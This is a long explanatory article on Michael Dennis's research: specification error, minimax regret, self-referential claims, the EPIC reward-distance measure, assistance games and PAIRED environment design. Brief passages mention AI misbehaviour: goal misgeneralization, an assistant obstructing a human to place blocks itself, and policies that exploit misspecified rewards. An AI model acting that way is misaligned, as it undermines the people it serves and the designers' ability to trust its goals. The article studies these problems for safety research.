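# Michael Dennis on environment design, reward comparison and assistance

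## Michael Dennis's career and his theory of problem specification

Michael Dennis is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind. He studies how to get good behaviour from an AI system when nobody can write down the whole problem it should solve. For example, a designer who wants a robot to tidy a warehouse has to provide something explicit, such as a simulator and a scoring formula, which always leaves out some details of the warehouse. Dennis works on what to include, how a system should act in situations the description doesn't cover, and how to generate training environments to cover the gaps. His work draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

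Dennis earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. His dissertation, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (2023), is dated Fall 2022 on its title page, but the university's repository lists it under 2023. By 2024 he had moved to Google DeepMind, according to Hughes and Dennis (2024), a conference paper on open-endedness, which is a system's capacity to keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. An undated profile from the AI safety research-training programme MATS, *Michael Dennis*, lists him as a research scientist on DeepMind's Open-Endedness team who contributed to Genie 1 and 2, models that generate interactive environments.

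Dennis wrote most of his papers with others. ML Anthology's index page *Dennis, Michael* lists seven from 2020 to 2023, all with co-authors, and he is first author of one. He is the sole author of his dissertation, though its chapter on environment design comes from a paper he wrote with Natasha Jaques, Eugene Vinitsky, Alexandre Bayen, Russell, Andrew Critch and Sergey Levine.

### Policies, levels and regret

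Suppose an agent is in a maze and can see only the squares near it. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, such as "keep a hand on the left wall". The reward function is the formula that scores its behaviour, such as 100 points for reaching the goal, minus one point for every step. The designer has specified that the maze has walls and a goal but has left their positions open. A level is one complete maze, with every position fixed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the term in the same way, and measures a policy's value in a level by its expected return, the total reward it collects there, with later rewards usually counting for less.

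Suppose the shortest route takes 10 steps and the agent needs 40. The best achievable return is 90, the agent gets 60, and the difference of 30 is its regret. In symbols, with $V^{\theta}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\theta}(\pi')-V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

If walls seal off the goal, the best an agent can do is stand still and score zero. An agent that does this has a poor return but no regret.

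### Writing down the wrong problem

Dennis divides every use of AI into two steps. Someone translates a vague real-world problem into an explicit problem specification (a reward function, data, a simulator), and then a computer solves the specified problem. Computer scientists have put most of their effort into the second step. Dennis argues that cheaper computation, better algorithms and more data have made solving so effective that the translation is now often the bottleneck. He supports this with examples rather than measurements: recidivism predictors that learn the biases of their data, medical-imaging systems that pick up spurious correlations, and self-driving cars that meet situations nobody foresaw. He counts data as part of the specification, even where the trouble looks like an ordinary data shortage, which makes the thesis broad and rather hard to refute.

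No one can specify the real world completely, so Dennis treats writing a specification as lossy communication. He compares it to JPEG image compression, in which the encoder discards fine detail that people hardly notice and the decoder fills in something that looks much the same. A designer should likewise leave out whatever the computer can fill in without harming the resulting behaviour. A specification is good if a computer's solution to it serves the designer's ends, even if the specification barely resembles the world.

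The formal version has a designer who knows the true distribution of the unknown features of the world and a solver that does not. The designer hands over a specification $P$ and gets back a policy $\pi^P$. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that is best for the true problem. The specification error is the utility lost by writing $P$, with expectations taken over the true world:

$$SE=\mathbb E[U(\pi^*)]-\mathbb E[U(\pi^P)]$$

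Now take $P$, replace each false claim in it with the true one, and add nothing else. Call the policy that results $\pi^{\perp}$. Then

$$SE=\underbrace{\mathbb E[U(\pi^*)]-\mathbb E[U(\pi^{\perp})]}_{\text{underspecification}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[U(\pi^{\perp})]-\mathbb E[U(\pi^P)]}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the split is true by construction. It is still useful, because omissions and false claims call for different remedies. The misspecification error is negative when a false claim happens to make up for an omission, because correcting the claim then makes the policy worse.

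Dennis illustrates the two errors with a car whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver can steer into a wall at 200 metres or another at 800, and there is a cliff at the bottom. The driver has not been told the car's speed or how much damage a crash would do, but the nearer wall is the better choice regardless, because the car only gains speed. The description therefore has no underspecification error, even though it leaves out this information. A wrong figure for the speed would also do no harm, but a false assurance that the car will stop before the cliff would be fatal.

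The value of a detail depends on what else the specification contains. Suppose a quiz has two true-or-false questions and awards 10 points if either answer is right. Guessing blindly earns 7.5 points on average, so knowing one answer adds 2.5, and knowing the other as well adds nothing. If both answers must be right to earn the points, knowing one still adds 2.5, but knowing the second as well adds another 5. Dennis builds a small algebra out of such cases, in which the values of claims overlap like areas in a Venn diagram, except that some of the areas can be negative.

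For false claims, Dennis considers how easily an error changes the agent's decision. If an agent must guess a bit and the true odds are near even, a small error in the stated odds is enough to change its guess. If the agent also has a safe option that gives most of the prize, the stated odds must reach about 90% before it abandons that option. Dennis says that changing the guess can reduce performance dramatically. This is too strong as a claim about expected performance, because the two guesses have almost the same expected payoff when the true odds are near even, although the payoff in each particular world does change a lot.

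On this account, a designer should stop adding detail when the next detail would add more misspecification error than it removes in underspecification error. Dennis imagines many bit-guessing games with different prizes and safe options. The designer may state the odds for as many games as they like, but each statement contains random error, and the solver treats unstated odds as even. A sensible designer begins with the games where the prize is large and the odds are lopsided, because the information is valuable there and a small error rarely changes the solver's choice. Later games offer less to gain, and eventually the errors do more harm than the information does good. In practice, nobody can find that point without knowing the true problem, which Dennis assumes the designer knows. For future work, Dennis suggests procedures that would let an unsure designer ask the system which details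 matter.

### Three ways to fill a gap

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when no probabilities are given. Treating every possibility as equally likely is only one of them, and the rules can each lead to a different choice. In the maze example, suppose there is a limit of 50 steps and the solver has three policies to choose from. "Dash" walks straight towards the goal and gives up at the first wall, five steps in. "Search" follows the walls until it finds the goal or runs out of steps. "Stand still" does nothing.

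| Policy | Open room | Labyrinth | Sealed goal | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 90 | −5 | −5 | 26.7 | −5 | 60 |
| Search | 60 | 55 | −50 | 21.7 | −50 | 50 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Under the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace, the designer treats the three levels as equally likely and picks Dash. Under Abraham Wald's maximin rule, the designer compares policies only by their worst return and picks Stand still. Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, the designer picks Search, the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

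Each rule corresponds to a way of training agents. Domain randomization, which trains agents on randomly drawn levels, corresponds to insufficient reason. Maximin corresponds to training against an adversary that builds the hardest level it can, which it can do by walling off the goal. PAIRED, the algorithm Dennis and his co-authors proposed, aims for minimax regret.

Dennis and his co-authors also prove that any minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, under two conditions. At least one policy must succeed in all those levels, and returns must fall into two bands, success and failure, with a gap between them wider than either band. The maze table meets these conditions, with successes from 55 to 90, failures from −50 to 0, and a gap of 55. The other two rules lack this guarantee, and in the table both lead to a policy that fails in the labyrinth.

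The conditions matter, though. If Search runs for 70 steps instead of 50, its return with the sealed goal drops to −70 and its largest regret rises to 70. Minimax regret then favours Dash, which never solves the labyrinth, because the modest penalty per step has made success and failure less distinct in the returns.

### A Bayesian designer and a non-Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and maximises expected utility. Insufficient reason fits that description because it assigns equal probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret do not, because the level that determines a policy's score depends on the policy. Dennis argues that it is sometimes impractical for a designer to replace these two rules with a well-chosen set of probabilities, even with careful thought.

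He uses chess as an example, where a Bayesian specification needs a model of the opponent. He says any model simple enough to write down will play imperfect chess, so an agent optimised against it doesn't need to play perfectly. The goal of getting the best result against the worst possible opponent is easy to specify, and the resulting policy does well against anybody. So a designer who uses Bayesian reasoning to choose a specification may choose one that produces a non-Bayesian agent.

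The conclusion is about how difficult a specification is to write down. Suitable probabilities generally exist, since in finite problems where policies may randomise, a standard result of game theory shows that the maximin policy is optimal against some distribution. Whether chess supports the conclusion depends on what "simple" means. A program a few lines long can play perfectly by searching the entire game tree, though it could not finish in any reasonable time. A designer could name that program as the opponent and stay Bayesian. Dennis cannot easily object that it would take too long to run, because he sets aside the difficulty of solving specifications at the outset.

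His stock-market example is more convincing. A designer may know that an agent will lose money by trading, yet have no short, true description of the market that implies this. "The market is perfectly efficient" is short, but Dennis points out that it is false, since better-informed traders do make money consistently. The useful fact is about this agent's ability to trade in this market.

### Claims about one's own success

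Dennis calls such statements self-referential claims. Formally, each is the set of strategy-world pairs for which the statement holds. One example is "You will not make that jump". Another is "the world is one of the worst for your policy", which is how he expresses maximin. An ordinary Bayesian agent can work out such beliefs from its model of the world, but a designer cannot assert them to it directly.

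He works through a case in which a friend's car has broken down on the way to an important event. Getting there is worth 25 and a mechanic costs 5, so paying for the repair yields a sure 20. There are six possible faults and time to try only one repair, so the friend should attempt it only if the chance of success is above 80%. The friend is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, but the actual fault is the ignition timing. If an adviser says that this plan will probably fail, the friend rules out water and becomes 90% sure of a blocked air intake. If they rule that out too, they move on to the next fault. The adviser means that the friend will be unable to fix the engine even after hearing the advice. If the friend applies that claim to every repair they consider, no repair seems more than 50% likely to work, and they pay the mechanic.

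This advice has a drawback that Dennis does not dwell on. It leads the friend to the right action, but through the false belief that adjusting the timing would also fail, when that is the only repair that would have worked.

That belief about an untaken action bears on an old dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what doing it would indicate about the world, while causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about. The usual test cases involve clones or perfect predictors, such as a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Someone truthfully tells the agent that the other player will play the same strategy. On what Dennis calls the agent-referential reading, the claim would still hold if the agent did something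 else. Cooperating then brings 2 points and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates, as evidential theorists would advise. On the strategy-referential reading, the claim covers only the strategy that the agent actually plays. The other player's move would then stay fixed if the agent did something else, and defecting gains a point whatever that move is, so the agent defects, as causal theorists would advise.

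Dennis observes that the dispute can arise without twins. The friend's plan and the engine's fault are independent, but both affect whether the repair works. Once the friend accepts that the repair will fail, the plan becomes evidence about the fault. If the plan is to drain the fuel, for example, then water in the fuel is not the problem. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider, and learning about it can link causes that were independent. Any advice about how one's plans will turn out creates such a link.

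The strategy-referential reading is circular, because the belief depends on the strategy and the strategy on the belief. Dennis proves that a consistent pair of belief and strategy still exists in finite problems, using much the same fixed-point argument that John Nash used for equilibria in games. The proof assumes that every strategy has at least one world in which the claim would be true, and that a claim true throughout a converging sequence is also true at its limit. Even when a consistent pair exists, an agent that breaks ties the wrong way may never settle on it. In an investment example, the agent can hear either of two contradictory claims and make that claim true by acting on it.

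A further theorem shows that if the claim also never favours an inferior strategy by pairing it with luckier worlds, the agent-referential reading leads to a choice that the strategy-referential reading permits. The twin dilemma does not meet this condition. Where the condition holds, Dennis recommends the agent-referential reading, which has no circularity.

Dennis sees uses in AI safety, where noticing a failure is often easier than fixing it. A designer might give a system the belief "I am unlikely to be correct when I ignore direct commands", or the belief that it probably picked the wrong goal wherever training left the goal ambiguous. He adds that these are not full solutions, since someone still has to build a system that acts well on such beliefs. He leaves it to future work to develop versions of planning and reinforcement learning that could accept self-referential claims. His proofs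 about those claims concern finite problems and agents that optimise exactly. Whether a neural network in training comes close to a minimax-regret policy has to be tested by experiment. The dissertation's experiments, in mazes and on a simulated hopping robot, test whether agents trained with PAIRED learn more complex behaviour and cope better with unfamiliar environments, but they do not measure how close the agents come to a minimax-regret policy.

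## Comparing reward functions, and assistance instead of reward learning

For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand. One remedy is reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from human feedback, such as demonstrations or choices between video clips, and then trains a policy on it. The designer still has to find out whether the learned reward matches what people want. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Adam Gleave, Dennis, Shane Legg, Russell and Jan Leike, proposed a way to measure this directly.

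Until then, researchers usually trained a policy on the learned reward and watched how it behaved. This is slow, because every check needs a full training run. It also makes bad behaviour hard to diagnose, since the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Even good behaviour doesn't show that the reward is right. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake shows up only when A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least.

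### How EPIC works

The new measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), needs no training run. Reward functions with very different numbers can favour the same policies, so comparing the raw numbers would not work. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

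EPIC's first step removes any shaping by converting each reward function $R$ to a canonical form. Write $m(s)$ for the average reward for leaving $s$ when the action and the next state are random, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over random states. The canonical form is then

$$C_R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma\,\bar m$$

If shaping has raised the potential of $s$, every reward for leaving $s$ falls by the same amount. The average reward for leaving $s$ falls too, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The second step takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards, over transitions drawn from a "coverage distribution" that the evaluator chooses:

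$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Gleave, Dennis and their co-authors prove that shaping either reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

For example, suppose a robot can move between a dock and a shelf or stay where it is, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. "Delivery" gives 1 point for each trip from dock to shelf. "Shaped delivery" doubles that and adds shaping, with a potential of 4 at the shelf and 0 at the dock. "Guarding" gives 1 point for each step the robot stays at the shelf. All four moves get equal weight.

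| Move | Delivery | Shaped delivery | Guarding | Delivery, canonical | Shaped delivery, canonical | Guarding, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.125 |
| Dock to shelf | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Shelf to dock | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| Shelf to shelf | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.625 |

The two delivery rewards have a distance of 0 even though they look different, because one's canonical form is exactly twice the other's. Delivery and Guarding have a correlation of −0.12 and a distance of 0.75.

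The main theorem limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be the best policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the return measured by $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reward. At every time step, each transition must be at most $K$ times as likely under either optimal policy as it is in the evaluator's coverage distribution. If that distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no such $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply. This version assumes finitely many states and actions, and a second version covers continuous spaces if the rewards are smooth enough.

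The bound is very loose. A robot that starts at the dock and optimises Guarding goes to the shelf and stays there, which earns 1 point under Delivery. The best Delivery policy shuttles back and forth and earns 1.33. The regret is therefore 0.33, while the theorem's upper bound is at least 48. The theorem is more useful for describing the limit. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret, even in an environment the evaluator has never seen, provided the coverage condition holds there.

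### What the experiments found

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards. In a small grid, two rewards had the same optimal policy when the agent always moved as intended, but EPIC put them 0.27 apart. This was correct, because the best routes differ once the agent can slip off a cliff. On a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, while two simpler measures gave them distances of 0.56 and 0.58.

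They then used four methods to learn rewards for a maze, and added "Mirage", a reward designed to make the measures give misleading results. Mirage matches the true reward except at one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of both. It also gives the true return of policies trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. AIRL infers rewards from demonstrations.

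| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
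| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance gave good returns in both mazes, though the evidence is only two good rewards and two bad ones on a single task. The results also show a problem with judging rewards by behaviour. AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. Anyone watching them would have approved both rewards, but new agents trained on those rewards fail. In the new maze, policies trained on the preference-based reward even scored higher than policies trained on the true reward, a difference that can only come from the training.

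The Mirage reward shows how much EPIC's results depend on which states the sample covers. The random policy rarely reached the remote spot and the expert policy gained nothing by going there, so EPIC scored a disastrous reward as nearly perfect on samples from either one. On the mixed sample, EPIC's score revealed the problem.

### Later criticism and use

EPIC's averages include transitions between states that no agent could make. Gleave and his co-authors intended this, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Blake Wulfe and colleagues objected that a learned reward is unreliable on transitions unlike its training data. Their measure, DARD, uses transitions closer to physically possible ones.

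Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, made a more basic criticism, and Gleave was one of the co-authors. EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function, but a user cares about the gap between the best and worst returns any policy could get. If that gap is 1 point, losing 1 point is total failure, however large the numbers in the reward function are. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. STARC measures avoid both problems by taking the environment's dynamics into account. One of them uses the canonical form

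$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb E_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is a next state the environment could actually produce and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. The distance then limits worst-case regret from above and below, and any other measure that does both must agree with it up to constant factors. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this measure's correlation with regret was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

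*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* had already explained why EPIC gives no lower limit on regret. In an environment that ignores the agent's actions, every policy does equally well and regret is zero whatever the rewards, so no distance can give a lower limit that holds in all environments. STARC gives one by fixing the environment, which makes it the better choice when the evaluator can sample from the environment where the agent will work. It is also harder to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues got a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, where the right answer is 0, although the measure still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that computing $V^\pi$ can take nearly as much work as the training that such measures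 are supposed to avoid. They propose a variant of EPIC for sparse data, which covers few of the conceivable transitions. In a ten-by-ten grid, for instance, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions.

Researchers still use EPIC when they have a true reward to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as the natural setting for such measures. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that fine-tuning brought vision-language models' rewards closer to the true ones. The benchmark in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simplified version for rewards that depend only on the state.

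*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers had language models write reward functions, train policies on them and revise them. The rewards were much closer to the benchmarks' own rewards than chance, with distances of 0.2 to 0.3 on one set of robot tasks, against a chance level of 0.65. But the distance was almost uncorrelated with the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on that set and +0.08 on another), and revision did not generally reduce the distance.

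This is consistent with the theorem, which is about optimal policies. A policy trained for a limited time also depends on how easy the reward is to learn from, and EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, which is meant to make learning easier. The researchers also drew their transitions from competent policies, much like the expert sample that missed Mirage. So a small distance is poor evidence about how a short training run will turn out.

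Comparing a reward function with a reference reward also doesn't help if the reference is misspecified. On two simulated humanoid tasks in the same work, nine policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

### Learning the goal while acting

Assistance is another way to handle an unknown reward. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors including Dennis, argues for it. This account is second-hand, based on Shah's explanation on the podcast TalkRL. He said that the idea came from earlier researchers and that the paper aimed to explain its advantages.

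In reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and passes the estimate to a second module, which acts on it. In assistance, a single policy does both. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the unknown goal as $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$ and takes actions $a^H$. The assistant takes actions $a^R$ and sees only what has happened so far. Both try to maximise the same quantity:

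$$J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The assistant gets no separate reward for learning $\theta$. It asks or watches only when the information will help it act.

Suppose a robot has one day to paint a shed. The owner, who is in meetings until noon, wants it either green (60% likely) or white. The robot has to prime the shed in the morning to finish on time. Grey primer suits both colours and gives a shed worth 10 points. Dark primer makes a green shed worth 12 but ruins a white one. A shed painted the wrong colour is worth nothing. Phoning the owner during a meeting loses 3 points, and asking at noon loses 1.

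A robot with separate stages has to finish learning before it starts work. If it phones, it can match the primer to the answer and expects 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 8.2 points. If it doesn't, its second module has only the 60/40 odds to work with, so it uses dark primer and paints the shed green, for an expected 7.2 points. An assistant can apply grey primer, ask at noon and then paint the right colour, for 9 points. Giving up the better green finish to keep white possible is worthwhile only because the assistant expects an answer. If the penalty for phoning were less than 2.2 points, the assistant would phone first.

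According to Shah, alternating between the two modules doesn't solve this. In the shed example, the second module would still choose dark primer in the morning, because it doesn't plan for what the first will learn at noon. Shah described two other advantages of assistance. An assistant skips questions that won't affect its plans, such as where the owner would hide if Martians landed. It can also help partway through a task, for instance by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie.

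### Can anyone build such an assistant?

Shah's argument concerns ideal agents. A real assistant would have to track the probability of every possible goal and plan around what it might learn, which is intractable in general. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of cases with an exact solution. In these cases, the human's first action reveals the goal to an assistant that interprets the action as a signal.

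Another objection is that assistance may not fit systems made by scaling up deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well on the training data, and any intelligence that results is in that program. To get the benefits of assistance, the program itself must stay uncertain about the user's goal and learn from the user. Developers cannot write this in and can only constrain behaviour on the training examples. Many programs fit those examples equally well, and some would stop behaving like assistants in new situations, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah partly answers this by separating the training method from the behaviour it produces. People giving feedback could reward a system for asking when something important is unclear. This encourages the right behaviour but doesn't determine what the program does outside the training examples.

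Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell but not Dennis, reply with a working system. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, without seeing the plan. The task has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, probably because its early guesses were mostly wrong and the reward also depended on the human's moves. The best PPO variant built 7% of the house. Among other fixes, they tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, but they warn that this could lead an assistant to obstruct the human so that it can place the blocks itself.

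AssistanceZero trains an assistant to pursue the goal it shares with the human. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan what the assistant does. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. The number of actions the human took fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. With a more realistic simulated human, the assistant built 26%, compared with 3% for one trained to imitate a human helper. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

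These results largely address the worry about tractability, but they are less informative about deep learning. The designers built in an explicit guess about the goal, but the assistant performed just as well when they switched off the search and let the trained network choose actions alone. The search is therefore mainly useful in training, and how such a network would treat a user with an unfamiliar kind of goal remains untested. The comparison also leaves out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, because the researchers found it hard to apply here. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can hardly judge whether one step left was helpful.

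They suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task got done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance to language models with no further training. The system lists possible intentions behind a request, simulates the user's answer to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, and satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for that model. In a question-answering test, it asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards.

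However, all the users were simulated, and the system looks only one step ahead. In the household tasks it had to ask all its questions before acting, so in the shed example it could not have primed first and asked at noon.

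## Experiments in generating training environments

Reward learning and assistance deal with gaps in the description of the goal. Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues addressed gaps in the description of the environment in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They proposed that the developer leave some features open, such as the positions of walls, and let an algorithm set them to suit the agent's current abilities. They called this unsupervised environment design (UED). Dennis and Jaques contributed equally to the paper.

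### How PAIRED works

Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The adversary builds levels, the protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second agent for comparison. One round of maze training goes like this:

1. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then one wall block at a time.
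2. Both agents play the finished maze several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. This estimates the protagonist's regret, with the antagonist standing in for the best possible player.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three learn from the result.

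As before, the goal is worth 100 points and each step costs one. An agent that fails uses up all 50 steps.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (goal walled off) | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Mastered | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| Just too hard | 70 | −50 | 120 |
| Harder still | 55 | −50 | 105 |

An adversary that only tried to lower the protagonist's return would do equally well with three of these mazes, including the impossible one. PAIRED's adversary gains nothing from the impossible maze, because the antagonist fails there too. It gains most from the maze that is just too hard for the protagonist, because the antagonist finishes that maze sooner than the harder one. Once the protagonist can solve it, the adversary has to build a more difficult maze, which creates a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

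The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If a maze has a solution that neither agent has learned, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is large.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing alone, and the adversary and antagonist also can't do better by changing together. To prove this, they treat that pair as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist and apply the minimax theorem.

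The condition about the adversary and antagonist changing together matters. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve spiral mazes. The adversary gains nothing by building one, since the antagonist would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve them, since the adversary never builds any. All three can therefore stay in equilibrium even though the protagonist can't solve spirals. Without this condition, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. The paper also acknowledges that networks learning against one another may never reach an equilibrium.

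The researchers trained agents on generated mazes and then tested them, with no further training, on layouts that a person had designed. They did five training runs for each method and ten trials per run.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

The methods differed much less on easy layouts. These results favour PAIRED, but its agents still failed most of the trials, and five training runs is a small sample. The researchers also tried versions in which whichever agent scored best served as the antagonist, so the adversary had no fixed partner. Those versions did worse, as one would expect if coordination between the adversary and the antagonist matters.

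### Finding useful levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train. In the maze task it must set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward, and the two agents it designs environments for keep changing. Random search turned out to work better. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021), to which Minqi Jiang and Dennis contributed equally, builds on an existing method called Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). PLR generates levels at random, scores how much the agent could learn from each, and stores the highest-scoring ones for repeated use.

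Originally, PLR trained the agent on new random levels as well as stored ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, this can leave the agent's worst-case regret above the minimum by up to twice the range of possible returns, multiplied by the share of random levels. If half the levels are random, that bound equals the whole range, which regret can't exceed anyway. Their "robust" PLR therefore uses new levels only for scoring and trains only on stored ones. On simulated versions of 20 Formula One tracks, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR with half as many training updates.

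Random search gets less effective as the number of possible levels grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which Dennis co-authored, introduced ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited levels that score well. On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works well in this type of maze but is hardly a general exploration skill.

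In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, again including Dennis, investigated why PAIRED had underperformed. The adversary tended to settle on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing task, it built simple tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist fell so far behind that it still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks after five million steps. The researchers tried rewarding more varied choices, replacing the learned adversary with ACCEL-style editing, and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With these changes, PAIRED beat robust PLR at car racing and roughly matched ACCEL in mazes. Much of its earlier weakness therefore came from the training procedure, which the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover.

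### Problems with the objective itself

Even an adversary that always finds the highest-regret level can stop an agent from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, including Dennis, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent cannot see which arm holds the goal. The correct arm earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. Guessing averages zero, while an agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret stays at 1 whatever the agent learns.

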